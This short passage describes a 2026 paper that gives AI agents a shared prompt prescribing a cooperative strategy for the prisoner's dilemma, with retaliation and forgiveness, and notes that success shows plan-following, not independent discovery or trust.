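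In one experiment, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) addresses the problem of trust by giving AI agents a shared plan, in a prompt that describes a particular cooperative equilibrium. For the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt prescribes cooperation, with three rounds of retaliation and then forgiveness if one player exploits the other. As the paper acknowledges, success in such a test shows that agents can follow a cooperative plan when they have good reason to expect the others to follow it too. It does not show whether they would have found the plan, or trusted each other to keep to it, without the prompt.
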